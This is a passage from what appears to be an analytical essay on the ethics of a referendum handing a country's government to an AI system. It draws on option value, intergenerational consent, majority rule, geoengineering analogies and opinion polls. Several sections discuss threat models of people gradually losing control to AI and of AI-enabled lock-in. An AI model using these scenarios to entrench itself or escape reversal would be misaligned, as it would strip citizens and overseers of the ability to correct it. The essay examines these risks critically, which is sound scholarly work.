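E stands for the expected value. The result can never be negative, because someone can always ignore what she learns and do what she would have done anyway. In this example, the country should be willing to give up as much as 6 for a working exit, so giving up 2 is well worth it. Waiting secures the same 6 but loses the 10 that the system would have brought in the first period, so it does worse than permanent adoption.

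If the ballot offered only permanent adoption, refusal and delay, a voter who compared them carefully would rightly choose permanent adoption. But the country would do better with adoption that has a working exit, which the ballot left out. Adoption with a working exit dominates refusal, since it is better whether or not there is a fault, so a campaigner could correctly claim that only a fool would refuse it. That claim would be wrong about permanent adoption, which leaves the country worse off than refusal by 20 if there is a fault.

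The exit has to work, though. If the country can't use it, or never finds out that there is a fault, the expected total falls to 10 and the 2 is wasted. If r is the probability that the country detects a fault and manages to leave, the expected total is 10 + 6r, which is better than permanent adoption only if r is above one third. A contract clause that lets parliament end the arrangement "at any time" would not be enough if the officials who could take over had all retired.

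Fisher stresses that the option has value only if the decision-maker learns something and is still free to act on it. Learning can be slow. If the system cut cancer screening, a five-year exit period could end before anyone noticed the extra deaths. People may also learn nothing by waiting, because some faults appear only when the system is running. If the country had waited without learning anything, it would have gained only 2 from adopting the system in the second period, instead of 8. It might learn from its neighbours, but only if they ran the system under similar conditions and reported the results honestly.

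Option value can be too small to change a decision. In the example, the exit is worth paying for if the probability of a fault is above one in fifteen, but a country with good reason to estimate the risk at one in a hundred would be wasting its money. The OECD describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica in which uncertainty justified preserving more forest, but valuing the forest's ordinary benefits correctly mattered much more. Ordinary people may value the chance to learn more highly. When researchers asked 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, the amount respondents would give up in exchange for a year to learn more was over 75% of what they would pay for the improvement.

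*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the prospect of learning favours committing less now in more cases than economists had recognised, but not for people with a strong enough preference for steady benefits from one period to the next. The argument for committing less now is simplest for all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to give up final authority, and harder to apply to choices of degree, such as how many of the transport ministry's tasks to automate this year.

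### When waiting is irreversible too

Delay is not automatically the cautious choice when both acting and waiting lead to permanent losses. A patient who dies while the country decides has lost more than any voter would lose from a handover. The OECD makes a related point about global warming. Governments can't recover the money they spend on cutting emissions if the danger turns out to be small, but they can't undo the warming if they wait.

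Suppose the AI system would prevent 4,000 hospital deaths in its first year. The probability that it has a fault is again one in five, and a year's delay would reveal whether it does. Delay would certainly result in 4,000 deaths that the system would have prevented. Waiting would save more lives on average than permanent adoption only if the fault would eventually kill more than 20,000 people (4,000 ÷ 0.2). Someone who recommends waiting "to be safe" should explain why she thinks a fault could be that bad.

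These deaths are a strong argument against delay but a weaker one against keeping an exit, because a system with an exit could still start saving lives at once. If the exit reduced the first year's benefits by a fifth, as in the example, 800 people would die whom the system could have saved. The exit would save more lives than it lost, on average, if the fault would otherwise kill more than 4,000 people. That threshold is much lower than 20,000, but the 800 deaths would be certain and the fault might not exist. A patient who died because the money went to training officials for an emergency would have a real complaint, even if the decision was right.

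Some people would keep the exit even if doing so led to more deaths on average, because they value self-government for its own sake. Others would think it wrong to let anyone die to preserve a power that voters may never use. Option value can't settle this disagreement, because it measures the benefit of being able to correct mistakes but not the value of people making those corrections themselves.

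### Binding people who never voted

The discussion so far has assumed that the people who make a country's choice will also live with it throughout. Feinberg's view of individuals depends on a similar assumption. As Arneson describes it, the present self has authority over the future self, so a young man may take up smoking although he knows that older smokers tend to regret it. The young man and the older smoker are at least the same person, but if a country closes its ministries in 2030, most of the people living with that decision in 2090 will not have made it.

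Feinberg's own account limits what today's voters can give away. If an owner orders his slave to kill someone, the slave is still responsible for the murder, because he could not have signed away the victim's right to live. Nobody can give up "what was not his in the first place". If each generation has its own right to a say in how it is governed, the present voters can't surrender their grandchildren's, even unanimously. (Those who vote no now are a separate difficulty.)

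In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* (September 1789), Jefferson calculated how long one generation could bind the next. He started from the principle that the earth belongs to the living, who may use it but not use it up. Using a French table of deaths by age, he calculated that half the people aged 21 or over at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. After that, most of those who could have agreed to a law would be dead. He rounded the figure to 19 years and concluded that every debt, law and constitution should expire after that time, and that enforcing one for longer would be "an act of force and not of right". People now live much longer, so in a rich country the same method would give a limit of over thirty years.

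Jefferson anticipated the objection that later generations can always repeal a law they dislike. He replied that a power of repeal is weaker than an expiry date, because people can't easily assemble, their representatives may be corrupt, and factions can block a change that most people want. His argument is even stronger for a handover to an AI system, because Parliament could use its power of repeal only if it had a government to put in the system's place.

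Madison replied the following February, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, that the idea was great but wouldn't work as a general rule. He doubted that a constitution could win people's loyalty if they had to renew it so often, and he feared that the country would have no government if they failed to renew it in time. He thought the effects would be worse for property laws, because as an expiry date approached, nobody would know what they would own, and property would lose value. Madison also denied that inheriting an obligation is always unfair. Later generations benefit from a war that repelled an invader, so they can fairly be asked to help pay for it, and those who enjoy the improvements made by the dead owe something in return.

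An AI system could create obligations of this kind. If the country borrowed heavily to install it and the next generation had far better hospitals as a result, they could hardly refuse to repay the loan just because nobody had asked them. But their duty to repay it would not oblige them to leave the system in charge of the hospitals.

Madison thought people tacitly accept the laws they inherit if they don't object. He saw no other way to explain how someone born into a society comes under its laws. Tacit acceptance is more plausible for a constitution that people can amend than for a system they can't replace, since silence is poor evidence of agreement when objecting would change nothing.

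Modern defenders of constitutions have a better argument. Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, considers how a constitution that limits later decisions can be compatible with the consent of the governed. According to Kis (2009), in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, Holmes answers that a crowd can't decide anything until it has agreed on how to decide. If people could reopen the voting rules during every vote, they would never reach a result. By making the rules hard to change, the founders give later generations a power to decide that they would otherwise lack.

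Constitutions also forbid some decisions altogether. These bans are usually compared to Ulysses having his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the sirens without swimming to his death. Jeremy Waldron, whose objections Kis sets out, thinks the comparison fails in two ways. Ulysses knows that the song will drive him mad, but a later majority that disagrees with the founders may be sane. And his crew follow precise instructions, but judges who apply a constitution have to interpret vague principles.

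Kis thinks precommitment can survive both objections. People who expect to be sane and to disagree can still have good reason to bind themselves to a procedure if it is more likely than the alternatives to produce correct decisions. They can also remain self-governing while letting officials use their own judgement, provided they keep those officials under adequate control.

A defender of the handover could cite the first half of this. If the AI system is more likely than future parliaments to decide correctly, perhaps voters should bind the country to its decisions, as they do with elected representatives or a constitutional court. But the second half rules out giving it final authority, because citizens no longer control a system whose decisions nobody can reverse. Most constitutions can be amended, even if it takes a two-thirds majority and several years. A few declare certain clauses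 unamendable, and in Germany these include the principle of democracy. That restriction binds later generations in order to protect their right to vote.

### How a way out disappears

Voters could reject anything permanent and still end up unable to go back. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people might lose their influence without any AI system trying to seize power or any sudden leap in what AI can do. In the paper's account, economies and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because economies and states cannot function without them. About 60% of American national income goes to labour. A state funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. If it were funded by taxes on AI companies' profits instead, it would need its citizens much less, even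 if they could still vote.

Skills could begin to disappear before the system starts work. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people stop training for jobs they expect AI to take and employers stop paying for the training. The resulting shortage of skilled people becomes a reason to adopt AI. In the invented country, students might turn away from hospital planning as soon as the government announced the referendum, so refusing would already be a slightly worse option by polling day.

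Suppose the law lets parliament take back control of the health budget from the system. The country has 5,000 officials who can run the budget without the system, and it would need at least 1,500 of them to take over again. Each year a tenth of them retire or find other work, and nobody replaces them. After n years, 5,000 × 0.9ⁿ are left, which is 1,569 after eleven years and 1,412 after twelve. During the twelfth year, the country therefore loses the ability to take back control, even though no vote takes place that year and the law hasn't changed.

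Dependence can also make staying the right decision at every step. If leaving would do voters 2 units of harm in the first year, they will leave over a fault that would do them 10. By the tenth year, hospitals, banks and courts may have rebuilt their work around the system, so that leaving would do 15 units of harm. Voters who discovered the same fault then would be sensible to put up with it. An observer might take their vote to keep the system as approval, when they would have left if leaving still did only 2 units of harm.

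Mill feared something similar from efficient officials. In *On Liberty* he warned that if all the ablest people worked for the government, the public would lack the practical experience to criticise or replace it. He thought the danger grew as the administration became more skilful. His example was Russia, where the Tsar could send any official to Siberia but couldn't govern without officials or against their will. A revolution might put a new ruler on the throne, but he would have to give his orders to the same bureaucracy. Mill contrasted this with the Americans of his day, who he believed could improvise a government anywhere because they were used to running their own affairs.

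His Russian officials were at least human, with relatives in the villages. They were treated in the hospitals they ran, and they could refuse an order that appalled them. An AI system might also have been trained to refuse such orders, but the public would be relying on that training instead of on officials who shared their lives.

One objection to the case for gradual disempowerment is that new technology has usually made people better off, and those whose jobs it took generally found others. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, while AI could replace human thinking across nearly all tasks. Another objection is that people would notice what was happening and stop it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that the pressures toward disempowerment reinforce one another, because companies that profit from replacing people can spend the profits on influencing governments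 and public opinion.

It is less clear that people who are no longer needed will lose their power. Retired people do little paid work, yet governments spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. Norway's government earns a great deal from oil and still answers to its citizens. But Norway was a democracy before it found the oil, and many states that became rich from oil under autocrats still have autocrats. This suggests that institutions that are already strong can survive a country's people becoming less necessary. There is much less reason for optimism about a country that closes its institutions at the same time.

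AI might even make it easier to return to human administration. It could record what retiring officials know, train their successors and run exercises in which people manage a hospital budget without help. A good AI system might preserve knowledge that an old ministry could lose when three people left, such as how its own pension system worked. But someone would have to request this work and fund it every year, when the money could instead go to things patients would see.

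AI could also make an arrangement last longer once it is in place. *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that advanced AI would make it technically possible for an institution to pursue the same goals for millions of years. Human institutions drift because founders die and their successors want different things, but software can be copied exactly, and a changed copy can be checked against the original and corrected. Jefferson derived his 19 years from a table of deaths, assuming that the people who made a law would soon be gone. A system that could run indefinitely would remove one of the ordinary ways later generations get free of earlier ones.

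Voters who accepted a system that parliament could replace have not agreed to keep it after parliament gradually loses that ability. By the twelfth year, the government would need to ask them again, and it could do so in a second referendum. But if most people voted no, the country would still have too few officials to run its hospitals without the system.

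## Can a majority consent for those who refuse?

If the government held its referendum and 96% voted yes, ministers would say that the country had agreed, but the other 4%, who with their children make up 400,000 of the ten million, would live under the system too. A surgeon may not operate on a woman who has refused, however many of her neighbours sign the consent form. Anyone who thinks a majority of voters can consent for those who refused must explain why a majority of neighbours can't consent for her.

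### Nobody receives the average

An average gain of 2,000 a year could also come with fewer losers and much heavier losses. Suppose 9.6 million people would each gain 2,500, while the other 400,000, who live in remote valleys where the system would close clinics and railway lines, would each lose 10,000. The gains total 24 billion and the losses 4 billion, which leaves 20 billion, or an average of 2,000 per person, although nobody would gain that amount.

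The table shows how much better or worse off people would be if the country accepted the offer instead of refusing it. It assumes that the valleys lose the same amount whatever the economy does.

| | Economy grows | Recession |
|---|---|---|
| Average resident | +2,500 | +1,500 |
| Someone outside the valleys | +3,021 | +1,979 |
| Someone in the valleys | −10,000 | −10,000 |

Refusing is dominated for the average resident, as the campaign says, and for everyone outside the valleys, but accepting is dominated for people in the valleys. A campaigner who calls valley residents irrational for voting no is judging their choice by figures that apply to other people.

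Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. The offer fails this test because it would make 400,000 people worse off. It passes the weaker compensation test that Posner defended, since the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off.

The government could turn the second kind of improvement into the first by making the winners pay. A levy of 417 a year on each of them would raise the 4 billion, leaving them 2,083 each and letting valley residents break even. This would remove much of the residents' complaint, but 10,000 is a forecaster's estimate of what a closed clinic costs each of them. A woman with a weak heart might not give up her clinic for any sum, and only she can say whether she would. The levy also has to continue for as long as the clinics stay closed, and after a full handover the residents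 would depend on the system to keep paying them. The payment does nothing for people who object to being ruled by an AI, some of whom are among the winners.

Requiring everyone's agreement would protect the valleys completely, but no large country could decide anything that way. If each of ten million people independently had a 99.9999% chance of saying yes, the chance that all of them would is 0.999999^10,000,000, or about 1 in 22,000. Anyone who held out could also demand a large share of the 20 billion in exchange for agreeing. A single refusal would affect other people as much as a majority's acceptance does. It would leave 9.6 million people each 2,500 a year worse off, and some hospital patients would die.

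### Consent by staying put

John Locke, in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1690), tried to derive majority rule from individual consent. Each person agrees to form one community, which must act as a single body. Since a body can move only one way, it goes where the greater number would take it. Anyone who joined has therefore agreed that the others may outvote him, since otherwise joining would have changed nothing. Locke also saw that unanimity was hopeless, because illness and business would keep some people away from any assembly and those who attended would disagree.

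On this account, a majority can bind the valleys only because the people there once agreed to belong. Locke relies heavily on that agreement when he discusses property. He writes that a government may not take any part of a man's property without his own consent, and explains two sections later that this means the consent of the majority or its representatives. Substituting the majority's consent for the man's own is fair to him only if he has already accepted majority rule.

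Since most people never sign an agreement to be governed, Locke relied on tacit consent. He argued that anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there for a week or travels on its highways agrees to obey its laws while she does so. This consent ends when she gives up any property she has there and leaves, and it doesn't make her a member of the society, which requires an express promise.

In *Of the Original Contract*, Hume argued that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages has no free choice to leave his country. Hume thought we might as well say that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's authority because he doesn't jump into the ocean and drown. He added that people can consent tacitly only if they think the matter depends on their choice. The clearest case he could find was a foreigner who settles in a country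 already knowing its laws.

The people in the valleys are like passengers who are awake when the others vote to change captains in mid-ocean. Staying aboard doesn't show that they accept the new captain, just as the sleeper's staying aboard doesn't show acceptance of the old one.

Hume also denied that the English revolution of 1688 rested on popular consent. A majority of seven hundred people, he wrote, had changed the succession for nearly ten million. Most of the ten million accepted the result willingly, but nobody had given them a choice. Hume considered consent "the best and most sacred" foundation for a government, but he thought governments hardly ever had it, least of all when they were new. A referendum on the AI system would be a great improvement because it would ask millions of people instead of seven hundred, but it wouldn't give the new government the consent of those who voted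 no.

A. John Simmons has raised the same doubt about modern states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation*, he and other critics accept that consent can create a duty to obey the law, but think too few people have consented, expressly or tacitly, for consent to explain a duty that everyone is supposed to have. Simmons's *Obligation, political* (2019) describes sceptics who conclude that most citizens have no such duty, even in decent states.

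Some philosophers have tried to repair the theory. Harry Beran wants states to ask each member formally for consent. Those who decline could leave, secede with like-minded others, or move to a territory set aside for dissenters. Critics doubt that agreement would be voluntary if these were the alternatives. Peter Steinberger thinks that people consent through ordinary acts such as voting, calling the fire brigade or sending their children to a public school. But a family in the valleys will ring the same number for an ambulance whoever runs the service, because there is no other. Voting is no better as a sign of consent, since the result applies equally to people who don't vote.

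Others argue from fairness that if people keep a useful scheme going by obeying its rules, anyone who benefits from it owes them the same obedience. George Klosko limits this duty to schemes that provide what people need for a satisfactory life, are worth what each person contributes, and share benefits and burdens fairly. By this standard, a man in the capital who voted no but gains 2,500 a year has a good reason to pay the levy. Without the levy, a woman in the valleys who loses 10,000 has almost no reason to cooperate.

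Chung and Schiff (2025), in *AI and the Social Contract*, compared AI in government today with five theories of the social contract, from Hobbes to Nozick, and found that it falls short of all five. They object that people seldom agree explicitly to decisions based on their data. If Hume and Simmons are right, people seldom agreed to officials' decisions either, so this objection doesn't distinguish AI from the governments that use it. Their complaint that people often cannot contest an automated decision is more specific. They mention screening tools that turned away immigrants, who had no real chance to find out why.

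### Losing a fair vote

Many democratic theorists think that people who lose a vote should obey the result because the procedure was fair, whether or not they consented. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on democracy describes Thomas Christiano's argument that, when citizens disagree about which laws are just, giving each an equal say publicly treats them as equals. On his view, someone who loses a vote and then refuses to pay her taxes is claiming a greater say than her neighbours. Daniel Viehoff argues similarly that obeying the result lets people live by common rules without the more powerful setting them.

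This explains better than tacit consent does why the valleys must usually put up with losing. If parliament closes their railway line after a fair vote, they can campaign to reopen it, but they should keep paying their taxes, even if parliament was wrong. Ten explains in *The Limits of Democratic Authority* that, on Christiano's view, citizens have to obey a law based on a mistaken idea of equality, as long as the law doesn't violate public equality itself.

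The argument gets weaker if the same people lose every time. Christiano thinks a democracy treats such a persistent minority as inferiors, even if the majority means well, and so loses some of its authority over them. With 4% of the vote, valley residents could lose every decision about hospitals for decades. A supermajority rule wouldn't help them, because 96% is more than any ordinary rule requires.

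A further problem is that a vote to hand over final authority abolishes the procedure that was supposed to justify it. If democratic decisions have authority because everyone has an equal say, a decision that takes away everyone's say removes the reason for obeying it. The encyclopedia entry calls this an undercutting limit, meaning that there is little or no duty to obey in the first place. In other cases the duty exists, but other considerations, such as the injustice of a war, may outweigh it.

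Defenders of the handover have a good answer to this, which is that the system would take power from everybody equally. Neither people in the valleys nor people in the capital would have a vote, so no citizen would rank above another. A single ruling AI might even treat citizens more equally than a parliament that listens to rich donors.

But the answer leaves out what dissenters respect when they obey, which is the judgement of their fellow citizens. If parliament closes a clinic, people in the valleys accept a judgement reached by a process in which their own votes counted. No citizen has made such a judgement when the system closes a clinic twenty years after the handover. The only vote left to respect is the original referendum, which wasn't about that clinic. The referendum may give dissenters a reason not to sabotage the system while engineers install it, but it is a poor reason to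 accept everything the system decides afterwards. Dissenters also can't look for allies before the next election, as the losing side in a democracy can.

Parliaments can give up some decisions without losing their authority. Many have let a central bank set interest rates, and hardly anyone thinks this frees the bank's critics from obeying the law, because a later majority can change the bank's powers. The same democratic argument applies to an AI system that schedules operations, as long as parliament could in practice take the job back.

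Locke set a similar limit. He thought a legislature can't transfer its power to anyone else, because the people authorised it "only to make laws, and not to make legislators". Parliament therefore couldn't accept the offer without asking the people. The people may choose a new form of government, even a monarchy, by majority vote. But nobody can give away more power than he has, and Locke believed that nobody has arbitrary power even over himself. By his standards, a referendum might install an AI system that ruled by published, settled laws for the public good, but not one that could decide each case arbitrarily.

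AI can help find goals that nearly everyone shares, but sharing a goal isn't the same as consenting to a policy that pursues it. On the platform Pol.is, people rate one another's statements, and the software picks out those that appeal to participants who otherwise disagree. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, think that such tools can help a public understand itself, but they warn against letting the results settle decisions. In their view, no collective will exists apart from the procedures people use to represent it, so software can't simply discover one. Suppose the platform reported that 98% of the country, including most people in the valleys, wanted shorter hospital queues. This could be true and important, but it wouldn't show that the valleys had agreed to lose their clinics.

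### Practices in which one decision covers everyone

When a city adds fluoride to its water to prevent tooth decay, everyone on the mains receives it. Usually a council, a parliament or the local voters decide, and no single household has a veto. Ireland's parliament made fluoridation compulsory in 1960, and a mother named Gladys Ryan went to court to stop it. The judges recognised a constitutional right to bodily integrity but ruled that fluoridation didn't violate it, noting that she could filter the water at home for a few pounds. Such decisions can be reversed. Calgary's council stopped fluoridation in 2011, 62% of voters chose to bring it back in 2021, and the city resumed in 2025 after replacing its equipment.

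Medical researchers sometimes assign whole villages or districts at random to receive a treatment or go without. Researchers in Yogyakarta, Indonesia, released mosquitoes carrying *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that makes it harder for the insects to spread dengue, in 12 of 24 areas. They reported in 2021 that the release areas had 77% fewer dengue cases. Community leaders approved the releases, and patients who gave blood samples consented individually. A family could refuse to keep a container of mosquito eggs in its garden, but it couldn't keep out mosquitoes released nearby.

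The Ottawa Statement of 2012, a set of ethical guidelines for trials of this kind, lets a community's leaders permit a trial but not consent on behalf of its members. An ethics committee may waive individual consent if the trial would otherwise be impracticable and the risk is minimal. Losing 10,000 a year would far exceed that limit.

A gene drive is a genetic change that an animal passes on to nearly all its offspring instead of about half, so it can spread through a wild population from a small release. By 2025, nobody had released one in the wild. Target Malaria, a research group that hopes to use gene drives against mosquitoes, began in Burkina Faso with modified mosquitoes that had no gene drive. It sought the agreement of nearby villages as well as the national regulator, though a villager who disagreed with her neighbours had no veto. In August 2025 the government halted the project.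 Halting it could work because these mosquitoes would die out without further releases. A gene drive might already have spread to countries that had never agreed to it by the time a government changed its mind.

Indigenous peoples have a stronger claim to refuse as a group. The UN's 2007 declaration on their rights forbids states to relocate them without their free, prior and informed consent, which means agreement given without pressure, in advance and with the relevant facts. For mines, dams and other projects on their land, states must consult them "in order to obtain" consent, which many governments interpret as a duty to ask but not to accept a refusal. A stricter Philippine law of 1997 defines consent as a consensus of all the community's members, reached under its own customs. Elsewhere, a member who disagrees with her people's decision may have no veto of her own. If the 400,000 in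 the valleys were an indigenous people with their own institutions, consent would have to come from them as a people, rather than from a 96% vote across the whole country.

### Consenting to a cooler planet

Philosophers have explored this problem most fully in writing about solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight away, for example with fine particles in the upper atmosphere. It might protect billions of people from heat while disrupting the rains that others depend on. Outdoor experiments are still small, and *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering*, in Physics Today, reports that publicly visible ones have met strong resistance. In 2021, Harvard researchers planned to test a balloon over northern Sweden without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, objected. The project's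 advisers recommended a delay, and Harvard gave up the experiment in 2024.

David Morrow, Robert Kopp and Michael Oppenheimer first approached geoengineering experiments through medical ethics, and proposed that researchers should need the consent of the global public, given through governments. In *Political Legitimacy in Decisions about Experiments in Solar Radiation Management*, they explain why the medical model doesn't fit. A patient can join a trial of an antidepressant without exposing the next patient to its risks. But a large geoengineering experiment involves everyone, and if each person had to agree, no such experiment could ever go ahead. They conclude that legitimacy should play the part in collective decisions that consent plays in individual ones.

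Morrow and colleagues borrow their test of legitimacy from Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane. A global institution needs the continuing consent of democratic states, to which Morrow and colleagues add the larger undemocratic ones. It must avoid serious injustice, stick to its stated mission and do more good than the feasible alternatives. It must also be open enough for outsiders to monitor it, challenge its aims and penalise its failures. Morrow and colleagues consider this last requirement the most important. They argue that even if the UN General Assembly voted unanimously to put benevolent experts in charge, the institution would be illegitimate if the public had no effective way to monitor and sanction it, because it could so easily abuse its power. If they are right, neither a 96% vote nor a 100% vote can make up for a lack of accountability afterwards.

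Wong, in *Consenting to Geoengineering*, thinks critics who reject geoengineering for lack of consent usually have only explicit consent in mind. Nobody could get explicit consent from everyone affected, and it is hard to see how a person's consent could be voluntary if she couldn't opt out. Others infer consent from people's acceptance of similar risks. A campaigner for the AI system might argue that people who let software plan their journeys and check their tax returns have in effect accepted software that sets the transport budget. Wong objects that such arguments assume people apply the same values in every part of life and never change them. They also let whoever judges two risks to be similar decide for everyone else. Hypothetical consent has the same difficulties as Posner's argument.

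Wong leaves open which of these models is right, arguing that the answer depends on what kind of democracy someone believes in. People who think citizens should take part in decisions directly will demand explicit consent, while those who favour representative government may be satisfied with less. This is a useful warning against treating one model as obvious, but it gives a country no way to choose if its citizens disagree about democracy itself. People in the valleys might insist that only their own consent could bind them, while those in the capital replied that parliament's consent was enough. Asking a majority to settle the question would assume that those in the capital were right.

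Two other papers defend geoengineering against its critics. Horton, Reynolds and colleagues (2018), in *Solar Geoengineering and Democracy*, argue that it is not inherently undemocratic, because technologies have no built-in politics and a democracy need not be deliberative. Pacaol and Tumulak (2026), in *Earned Consent*, argue that a refusal can be overridden when it comes from those whose emissions contributed most to the crisis. Their argument does not support overriding the valleys' refusal, because the residents did nothing to cause deaths in the country's hospitals.

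Geoengineering is a harder case than the invented offer in one respect, because there is no world parliament to authorise it, whereas the ten million already have elections, courts and a way to hold a referendum. But geoengineering leaves governments in place, so if they sprayed particles for ten years and regretted it, they could still meet and vote to stop. The particles would fall out of the upper atmosphere within a year or two, although a sudden stop could bring rapid warming. A handover changes who can make such decisions. The accountability that Morrow and colleagues require would have to survive the handover that the voters were authorising. The researchers apply their test only to experiments, and think that full deployment might have to meet a stricter one.

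The parallel also fails because a government can do much of its work differently in different places. An AI system could run the capital's hospitals while people went on running the valley clinics, whereas nobody can cool the capital's climate without affecting the valleys. Separate arrangements might cost more per patient, and some things, such as a single national tax code, are harder to split. But where a separate arrangement is feasible, the government can't justify overriding the valleys by saying that one decision had to cover everyone.

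## What have people said when asked about AI in government?

One poll question comes close to the invented offer. Around the start of November 2025, Rasmussen Reports and the campaigning website StoppingSocialism.com surveyed 1,496 likely American voters under 40. According to Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025), the poll asked whether, if AI kept improving, they would support a proposal to "take power away from most human lawmakers" and let an advanced AI make most policy decisions instead. 41% said they would, 49% said they wouldn't and 10% weren't sure.

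The pollsters introduced the question by noting that many Americans are unhappy with their officials. They mentioned no risks and didn't say whether anyone could undo the change. They then asked about letting AI determine people's rights under a revised Constitution (36% in favour, 56% against) and letting it control the world's largest militaries to reduce deaths in war (35% and 56%). Support was nearly the same for these very different proposals, so many respondents were probably expressing a general attitude to AI, or to politicians, instead of judging each plan.

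### Better decisions, but not the final say

The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that wants the public to have more say over AI, runs international online surveys called Global Dialogues. In the fourth round, with 1,052 people in 68 countries, nearly 38% believed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than government representatives, according to Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*. In the ninth, with 1,103 people in 69 countries, 36.6% thought AI could do better than elected representatives. But *Democracy and AI* (2025), the project's review of the year, puts the figure at 58% for *local* elected representatives. With groups of this size, a gap of twenty points is unlikely to be due to chance alone. People may think less of local politicians, or the rounds may have offered different answer choices.

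The ninth round also asked people to suppose that AI decides more accurately than humans. The Collective Intelligence Project reports that 65.8% still said AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence. When asked how they would like their community to make decisions, 49.7% wanted an AI that helped them understand the issues and left the decision to them, while 8.4% chose a human deciding for them and 3.7% chose an AI doing so. In every demographic group, at least 45% agreed with the explanation that humans should decide because humans are the ones affected.

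Many people therefore seem to accept something like Estlund's distinction between being right and being in charge. But the participants were mostly young, urban and used to the internet, and the Collective Intelligence Project doesn't present them as representative of any country. "More accurate" is also a much weaker attraction than 4,000 fewer hospital deaths a year, and respondents give up nothing by answering "never" in a survey.

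Answers depend heavily on what pollsters ask people to compare AI with. In a 2021 poll by IE University in Spain, a majority of Europeans wanted AI to replace at least some of their politicians, according to Interaksyon's *Could AI replace politicians?* (2026). The Jakarta Post (2026) puts the figure for China at about 75%, and finds this unsurprising because rule by AI would draw its legitimacy from results instead of elections. Yet when a German survey asked only about using AI in political decisions, about 15% were in favour. Support for replacing some politicians may mostly reflect people's opinions of politicians rather than of AI.

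### American polls on superintelligence

Most recent American polls ask whether anyone should build superintelligent AI, not whether it should govern. Several were sponsored or reported by people with a view on the answer. The Future of Life Institute, which published *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), campaigns for such limits. The progressive news site Common Dreams reported a Data for Progress poll on a bill to ban superintelligence. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a poll for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a politician whom the AI industry had opposed. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) summarises a poll by the communications firm Bryson Gillette, which defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including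 research, strategy and persuasion. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) discusses a poll by Blue Rose Research.

| Poll | People asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 adults | Three-quarters want strong regulation of AI development |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Over 1,300 likely voters | 68% support pausing advanced AI and banning superintelligence; 25% oppose |
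| Poll for Bores's organisation, September 2026 | 1,502 registered voters | Half say AI is moving too fast |
| Bryson Gillette, September 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | 58% oppose companies building superintelligent AI; 61% expect humans to keep little or no control |
| Blue Rose Research, November 2026 | Just over 2,000 adults | 68% want humans making all major decisions; 59% reject a world run by superintelligent AI |

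The Blue Rose poll is the most relevant to the offer, because it asked about the futures that AI companies describe as success. Teslo concludes that Americans are rejecting AI "gone right", not only AI that goes wrong. That may be true, but people don't always accept what a pollster asks them to suppose. A respondent who hears about a harmonious world run by AI may reject it because she doubts it would stay harmonious, not because she objects to such a world.

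These opinions may also change easily. In the poll that Gold reports, Democrats and Republicans agreed that the public should decide the future of AI development, but AI ranked last among 13 issues that voters said they cared about. A campaign for the offer would be trying to persuade many people who had hardly thought about it.

### Advising or deciding

Experiments can separate the effect of AI's role from people's general feelings about politics by giving different people different versions of the same decision. In an early example, *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, Starke and Lünich (2020) assigned 572 people to read about decisions by EU politicians, by an AI system, or by both together. The study measured three kinds of perceived legitimacy: whether citizens have a say, whether the process is sound, and whether the results are good. Participants thought the existing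 arrangement gave citizens the most say. On process and results, they rated politicians working with AI no worse than politicians alone. According to the review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), they consistently saw decisions by AI alone as illegitimate.

*How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence in public sector decisions?* (Haesevoets and colleagues, 2024) reports three British studies in which people wanted AI to have some weight in decisions, but considerably less than politicians, citizens or experts. They wanted it to advise, not decide. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which more than 60% would approve of giving AI 25% of the weight in a decision and politicians 75%.

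In a more realistic German experiment, Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026, *With AI through the energy crisis?*) asked 1,205 people about choosing sites for wind turbines. Some read that a citizens' council proposed the sites, and others that an AI system did, using data that included how well local people would accept the turbines. In both versions, a human regulator had to approve the sites. Participants felt that citizens had slightly less say in the AI version, but the researchers detected no difference in how participants judged the process or the results. Presenting energy as a matter of national security made no significant difference either. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who fears that governments could win acceptance for AI just by declaring an emergency, but in this study a human still made the final decision.

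### When the AI does well

A campaign for the offer would stress its benefits, so the most useful experiments are those in which participants learn how well the AI performs. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, gave 1,201 British participants short descriptions of how the state handles taxes, welfare claims and bail. In some versions, human officials did the work. In others, AI did it with clear benefits, and some of these added a paragraph about a drawback: the government would come to depend on AI and lose its own expertise, people couldn't properly challenge the AI's decisions, or nobody could see how it reached them.

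When people read only about the benefits, their trust in government rose from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale, but their agreement that the country was losing control over important decisions also rose, from 4.14 to 4.50. Among people who also read the paragraph about dependence, that agreement averaged 5.43, and 81.6% leaned towards feeling a lack of control, compared with 45.4% when officials did the work. This group trusted the government less than people did when human officials did the work, and about two thirds wanted the state to use less AI.

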